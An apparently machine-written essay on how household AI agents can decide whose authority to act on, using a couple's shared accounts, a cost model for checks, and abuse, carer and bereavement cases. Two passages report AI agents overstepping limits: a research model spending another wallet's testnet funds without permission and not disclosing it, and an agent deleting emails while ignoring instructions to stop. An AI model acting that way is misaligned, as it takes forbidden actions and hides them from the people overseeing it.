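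This rule fails when Ben asks for the washing machine receipt and the agent searches Ana's email. Ben isn't trying to misuse anything, so there is no obvious misuse for the agent to notice. The rule would also miss most deliberate abuse, since someone who wants to track a partner can say he worries when she drives at night.

The agent could instead follow the account holder, who signed the contract and whose name it can usually find on the page. This would protect Ana's mailbox from Ben, but it would also let him suspend the phone line she depends on, because the line is in his name. It wouldn't help the agent choose between them at the bank, where both are holders.

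The third rule is to require the affected person's agreement. It gives the decision to the person who has to live with the result, and it's the only one of the three rules that would protect Ana's phone line from Ben. But almost anything done in a shared home affects someone else. Ben would need Ana's approval to change the broadband plan, and Ana would need her sister's approval to let an agent summarize her own inbox. Worse, Ana would need Ben's approval to move her savings or stop sharing her location with him.

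Each rule works only for some things, so an agent would do better to start from what the action would change. Ana should decide about her messages, location and personal logins, no matter who pays for them. Ben can choose a cheaper phone plan because he signed the contract, as long as Ana keeps her service. Either can pay ordinary bills from the joint account. If Ana wants to change something that is hers alone, Ben's interest in knowing about it doesn't give him a say.

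### When is a check worth the trouble?

This division doesn't help if the agent can't tell whether Ben already has Ana's permission. In that case, the agent can go ahead, check or decline. The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate the choice.

Let p be the chance that Ben has authority, and H the harm if he doesn't and the agent goes ahead anyway. A check costs c in time and annoyance, and q is the chance that it exposes a lack of authority when there is one. If the agent acts without checking, the expected harm is (1 − p)H. If it checks first, the expected loss is c + (1 − q)(1 − p)H, because some unauthorized requests will still get through. Subtracting one from the other shows that checking beats acting when

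q(1 − p)H > c.

Suppose there is a 95% chance that Ben has authority (p = 0.95), with H = 100 and c = 2. Asking Ben "Are you sure?" will rarely expose a problem, because he is likely to say yes whether or not he has authority. If q = 0.2, the question prevents an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.05 × 100 = 1, which is less than c. An independent check, such as a request to Ana's own phone while she has it with her, might have q = 0.9. It would then prevent an expected harm of 4.5, which is more than c, so it is worth doing.

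A more specific question to Ben could also be worthwhile. Asking "This mailbox is Ana's. Did you mean to search it?" would catch the mistake if he had assumed the mailbox was his. If the added detail raised q to 0.6, the question would prevent an expected harm of 3. It would be less effective against someone who knew whose mailbox it was.

Declining avoids the harm, but if Ben did have authority, he loses the benefit of the task. If that benefit is 10 and the probability that he had authority is p, the average loss from declining is 10p. The second column of numbers in the table shows a more dangerous request from someone whose authority is doubtful.

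| Response | Expected loss with p = 0.95, H = 100 | Expected loss with p = 0.5, H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 5 | 500 |
| Ask Ben "Are you sure?" | 6 | 402 |
| Check independently | 2.5 | 52 |
| Decline | 9.5 | 5 |

In the first case, the independent check is best and declining is worst. In the second, declining is best because even a good check lets through too many harmful requests.

These results depend heavily on p, which an agent can only guess. In the first case, if p were above roughly 0.978, the independent check would not be worth doing. No agent can estimate p for a stranger to within two or three percentage points, so developers shouldn't have it do this calculation before every task. The model is more useful for choosing general policies, such as always checking before an action that could lock someone out.

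A harmless action can still be unauthorized. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) describes an OpenAI research model that was updating a prototype for cryptocurrency trading and needed funds on a test network, where the currency has no real-world value. OpenAI hadn't given it a funded wallet or allowed it to use any it found. The model derived accounts from recovery phrases that developers commonly use, checked 362 addresses and spent from one that had enough.

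In its reasoning log, the model considered whether it had permission, then decided the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens were worthless. It told nobody that it had used another account's funds. OpenAI concluded that the model had relied on its own guess about the harm when it needed the account holder's permission.

An agent could reason the same way about searching Ana's mailbox for one receipt, but only if it doesn't know whether she has allowed it. If it knows she hasn't, it shouldn't go ahead just because the search probably won't hurt her.

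### Between going ahead and refusing

An agent often has better options than doing everything Ben asked or doing nothing. It can do the part that is clearly his to decide, or choose a step that is easy to undo. It can also ask him a specific question or ask Ana to confirm, and decline only if none of this works.

Workplaces already require different levels of approval for different types of action. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* divides actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and recommends approval for those that have wide effects or can't be undone quickly. In its example, an AI reads mailboxes on its own, but a person approves each message it deletes.

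Ranking reading as less risky than deleting doesn't work for a household, because reading is low-risk only when the agent does it for someone who is allowed to see the messages. If an agent deletes one of Ana's emails, she can often recover it from the trash, but nobody can undo the agent showing Ben what she wrote to her sister about leaving him.

Here is how the graded responses might apply to four of Ben's requests.

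| Ben's request | What the agent can do for Ben alone | When it should check | When it should decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the electricity bill from the joint account | Pay the usual amount to the usual company | The amount is unusual or the company's bank details have changed | The only card available is Ana's own, and she hasn't agreed |
| Find a receipt in Ana's email | Search his mailbox and the shop's order history | The receipt isn't there, so it needs Ana's approval for one search | Ana refuses or doesn't answer |
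| Change a recovery address | Change it on his own account | The account is Ana's, so it needs her approval from her own device | Ana refuses or doesn't answer |
| Switch on location sharing | Share his own location with Ana | He wants to see hers, so it sends her an invitation | He wants it on without her knowing |

**Paying the bill** needs the least checking, because the couple owe the money together and either can pay from the joint account, but the agent has to check which card it is using. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* explains that purchases through ChatGPT's wallet require approval and a biometric check, but that OpenAI's Dots agent can also make approved purchases with cards already saved on a merchant's website. If Ana paid the last electricity bill, the saved card may be hers, and Ben's approval of the purchase doesn't give the agent her permission to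 use it.

Reading Ana's email is often unnecessary, because the shop probably has its own copy of the receipt. If the agent does need her mailbox, it should ask her for limited access, such as one search for the shop's name, and give Ben only the receipt. Her approval should cover only that search. Tom's Guide similarly advises that approving one email shouldn't allow the agent to send others. If Ana has already told the agent that Ben may look for deliveries and receipts, it doesn't need to ask her again.

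The agent should consider whether Ana could undo an action without Ben's help. It's not enough that the agent could undo it, because the agent works for Ben. For example, if the agent changes the account's recovery address to Ben's, he can use it to reset Ana's password and lock her out. Only he could then change the address back, even though that just means typing in the old one.

For **switching on location sharing**, the agent has a particularly good alternative to judging for itself. It can send Ana an invitation that says who will see her location and for how long, and she can accept or ignore it. Ben can still pressure her to accept, but he can't use the agent to start sharing without her knowledge unless he is holding her phone.

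The agent should also explain what it did. If it tells Ben, "I found your receipt in the shop's order history," he can see that it stayed out of Ana's email. If it searched her mailbox by mistake, it should stop, tell Ben whose mailbox it was without repeating the contents, and tell Ana what it opened.

### Small tasks that add up

An agent that judges every request separately could still help Ben shut Ana out of the household's affairs. Suppose that over five weeks he asks it to do these things:

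1. Send the bank's text alerts about the joint account to his phone.
2. Send the statements to his email instead of theirs.
3. Change the password on the electricity account after a data breach.
4. Remove Ana from the family's cloud storage, because it's nearly full.
5. Delete her profile from the tablet, because she rarely uses it.

Each request has an ordinary explanation, and Ben has some authority over every account involved. But by the end, Ana no longer hears about withdrawals, can't see the bills and has lost access to the family's files.

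Under the checking model, nothing would stop this. If each step has H = 20 and the other numbers stay the same, an independent check prevents an expected harm of 0.9 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.9, less than its cost of 2, so the agent would go ahead all five times without checking. If it considered the five steps together, H would be 100, and one check would prevent an expected harm of 4.5, which is more than its cost.

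An agent without memory across sessions can't consider Ben's weekly requests together, because it doesn't remember the earlier ones. If Ana told it in January not to change the bank alerts, it also wouldn't know about her refusal when Ben asked again in February.

An agent can lose an instruction even if it has memory. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete but to wait for her approval, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction to wait seems to have been lost when the system compressed its working memory. The agent started deleting emails and kept going despite her messages telling it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to end it.

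Developers should therefore store important limits as permissions in the software, rather than rely on the agent to remember a conversation. In 2025, OpenAI recommended recording the agreed scope in a structured form that a platform could enforce and audit. The scope would have a time limit, after which the model would have to stop until someone confirmed a new one. Such a record could include both Ana's refusal and Ben's permission. It would have to persist across sessions, and Ben shouldn't be able to delete Ana's part.

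Even without any memory, an agent can also check what access will remain before it removes a way into an account. If the change would leave Ana with no access, or only access that Ben controls, the agent should ask her first, whatever happened last week. This check would catch the deletion of her tablet profile if she had no other way to reach what was stored there.

An agent in the electricity account would still miss the overall pattern, because it can't see who receives the bank's alerts and Ben could give each task to a different agent. An agent that could see the pattern would need access to most of the household's accounts, and would then hold a detailed record of Ana's life. It seems better to have each platform tell Ana when someone reduces her access, as long as the message goes to an address that is hers alone.

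### When a check puts someone in danger

All of these checks could hurt the people they're meant to protect. Suppose Ana is preparing to leave Ben because he is violent, and she asks an agent to move her savings, change her passwords and stop sharing her location. If the agent asks Ben to confirm any of these changes, it tells him that she is leaving.

The checking model leaves out the chance that a check alerts an abuser. If that chance is a and the resulting harm is D, checking adds an expected harm of aD. In the first example, the independent check was better than going ahead by 2.5. If D = 1,000, a 1 in 400 chance of alerting an abuser cancels that advantage. At 1 in 100, the check is also worse than declining.

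So an agent should ask for approval only from someone whose permission it still needs. If Ben wants to read Ana's email, the agent needs Ana's approval, and asking her doesn't put her at the same risk. If Ana wants to stop sharing her own location, she doesn't need anyone's permission, so the agent has no reason to contact Ben, even if he would like to know.

The bank account is harder. If the agent can work out from the statements how much Ana and Ben have each contributed, it could let either of them move their own share without telling the other, and it wouldn't need to decide who was abusive. If Ana had put in $6,000 and Ben $4,000, the agent would transfer up to that amount for each of them and ask for confirmation only above it.

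But someone whose partner has kept her from working may have contributed little. If Ana had paid in $500, this rule would leave her with almost nothing on the day she left. Letting either partner move half without notifying the other seems safer, although Ben could use the same rule to take money they need for rent. To move more than half, the agent should tell Ana that it would have to ask Ben, then let her decide whether to continue. She could then go to the bank herself without the agent having told Ben anything.

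An agent can cause harm by acting too quickly on Ana's request, even if it never messages Ben. If she says "make my accounts safe" and the agent changes every password within a minute, Ben will notice when his devices lose access. Survivors and their advocates have long faced this problem with ordinary security advice, and two studies from 2026 examined whether AI systems take it into account.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori et al., 2026) tested two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and two chatbots for survivors, Ruth and Aimee. The questions came from research on survivors and from Reddit and Quora. Experts graded 268 answers to questions from or on behalf of survivors, using guidance from organizations such as the National Network to End Domestic Violence in the US and SWGfL in the UK. They found fault with 86%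 of the answers for accuracy, completeness or safety. The share rated unsafe ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee.

The most common safety problems were omissions. The chatbots failed 88 times to warn survivors against tipping off the abuser while collecting evidence, and 80 times to warn that making changes could lead to escalation. In 11 cases, they suggested changing the passwords of shared accounts, which may be pointless if the abuser controls the account or device. Prakash and colleagues had prompted the general models to prioritize the survivor's safety, so the omissions weren't due to a lack of context.

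The researchers also surveyed 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse. Some found the advice too long or too hard to follow, and some worried that it didn't consider escalation.

*When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* used a larger set of 2,797 questions, taken from ten years of posts on a Reddit forum about stalking. The researchers collected 27,162 webpages from Google, 2,476 responses on Reddit and 250 answers from five chatbots. In the samples they checked by hand, they found damaging guidance in 17.3% of the webpages, 13.3% of the Reddit threads and 19.6% of the chatbots' answers. Every chatbot gave some advice that failed to account for escalation.

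The chatbots were therefore not much worse than the sources people already used. The models in the first study are also old now, and both studies graded written advice. If a chatbot tells Ana to change her passwords, she can still think about how Ben will react before she does it, but an agent that makes the same mistake may have already changed them.

An agent should therefore tell Ana what Ben is likely to notice, then let her choose the order and timing. She may want to save evidence first, or leave location sharing on until she is somewhere safe. NNEDV's Safety Net project advises survivors to plan before removing an abuser's access, and to look for help on a device the abuser can't monitor. The agent should ask whether Ben can see its chat history or notifications. It could also offer the number of a domestic violence hotline, where an advocate can help her plan.

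An agent can't assume that everyone who claims to be a victim is telling the truth. The Reddit study excluded 242 questions that seemed to come from people with abusive intentions, about 8% of all the questions about technology-facilitated abuse. Prakash and colleagues also found that all four chatbots sometimes helped potential abusers. Ruth and Aimee, the two designed for survivors, answered two-thirds of those questions.

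The agent can avoid judging claims of abuse by letting people control their own accounts and data without asking for a reason. Ana can stop sharing her location whether or not she says Ben is violent. If Ben says Ana is the abuser, the agent can help him secure his own accounts and find an advocate, but his claim doesn't entitle him to read her email.

### Carers and bereaved relatives

Strict checks can also wear out people who are doing nothing wrong. If Ana manages her father's finances because he has dementia, an agent that asks him to approve every bill will confuse him and may leave his electricity bill unpaid. Under the model's assumptions, a check never turns away someone with authority, but here it often would.

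It would be better for the agent to check Ana's authority thoroughly once. Suppose reading her power of attorney and confirming it with the bank takes ten times as much effort as asking her father about one bill. Spread over 40 bills, that is a quarter of the effort of asking him each time. The agent could then pay his usual bills without further questions until a set date, and ask again if Ana wanted something the document doesn't cover, such as access to his messages. If her father can still make some decisions, the agent should keep asking him about those.

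An agent can't get approval from an account holder who has died. If Ben died, Ana would need to deal with the phone plan in his name, and her own number might still depend on it. His saved password would probably still work, but logging in as Ben could break the carrier's rules and expose messages he never meant her to read. Apple and Google let people choose in advance who can access their data, and carriers have their own procedures for customers who have died.

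The agent can do much of the work without using Ben's login. It could find the carrier's instructions, list the household's subscriptions from the joint bank statements, and draft a request to transfer Ana's line. It should also warn her not to cancel Ben's number too soon, since she may need it to receive codes from banks and other companies while she settles his affairs.
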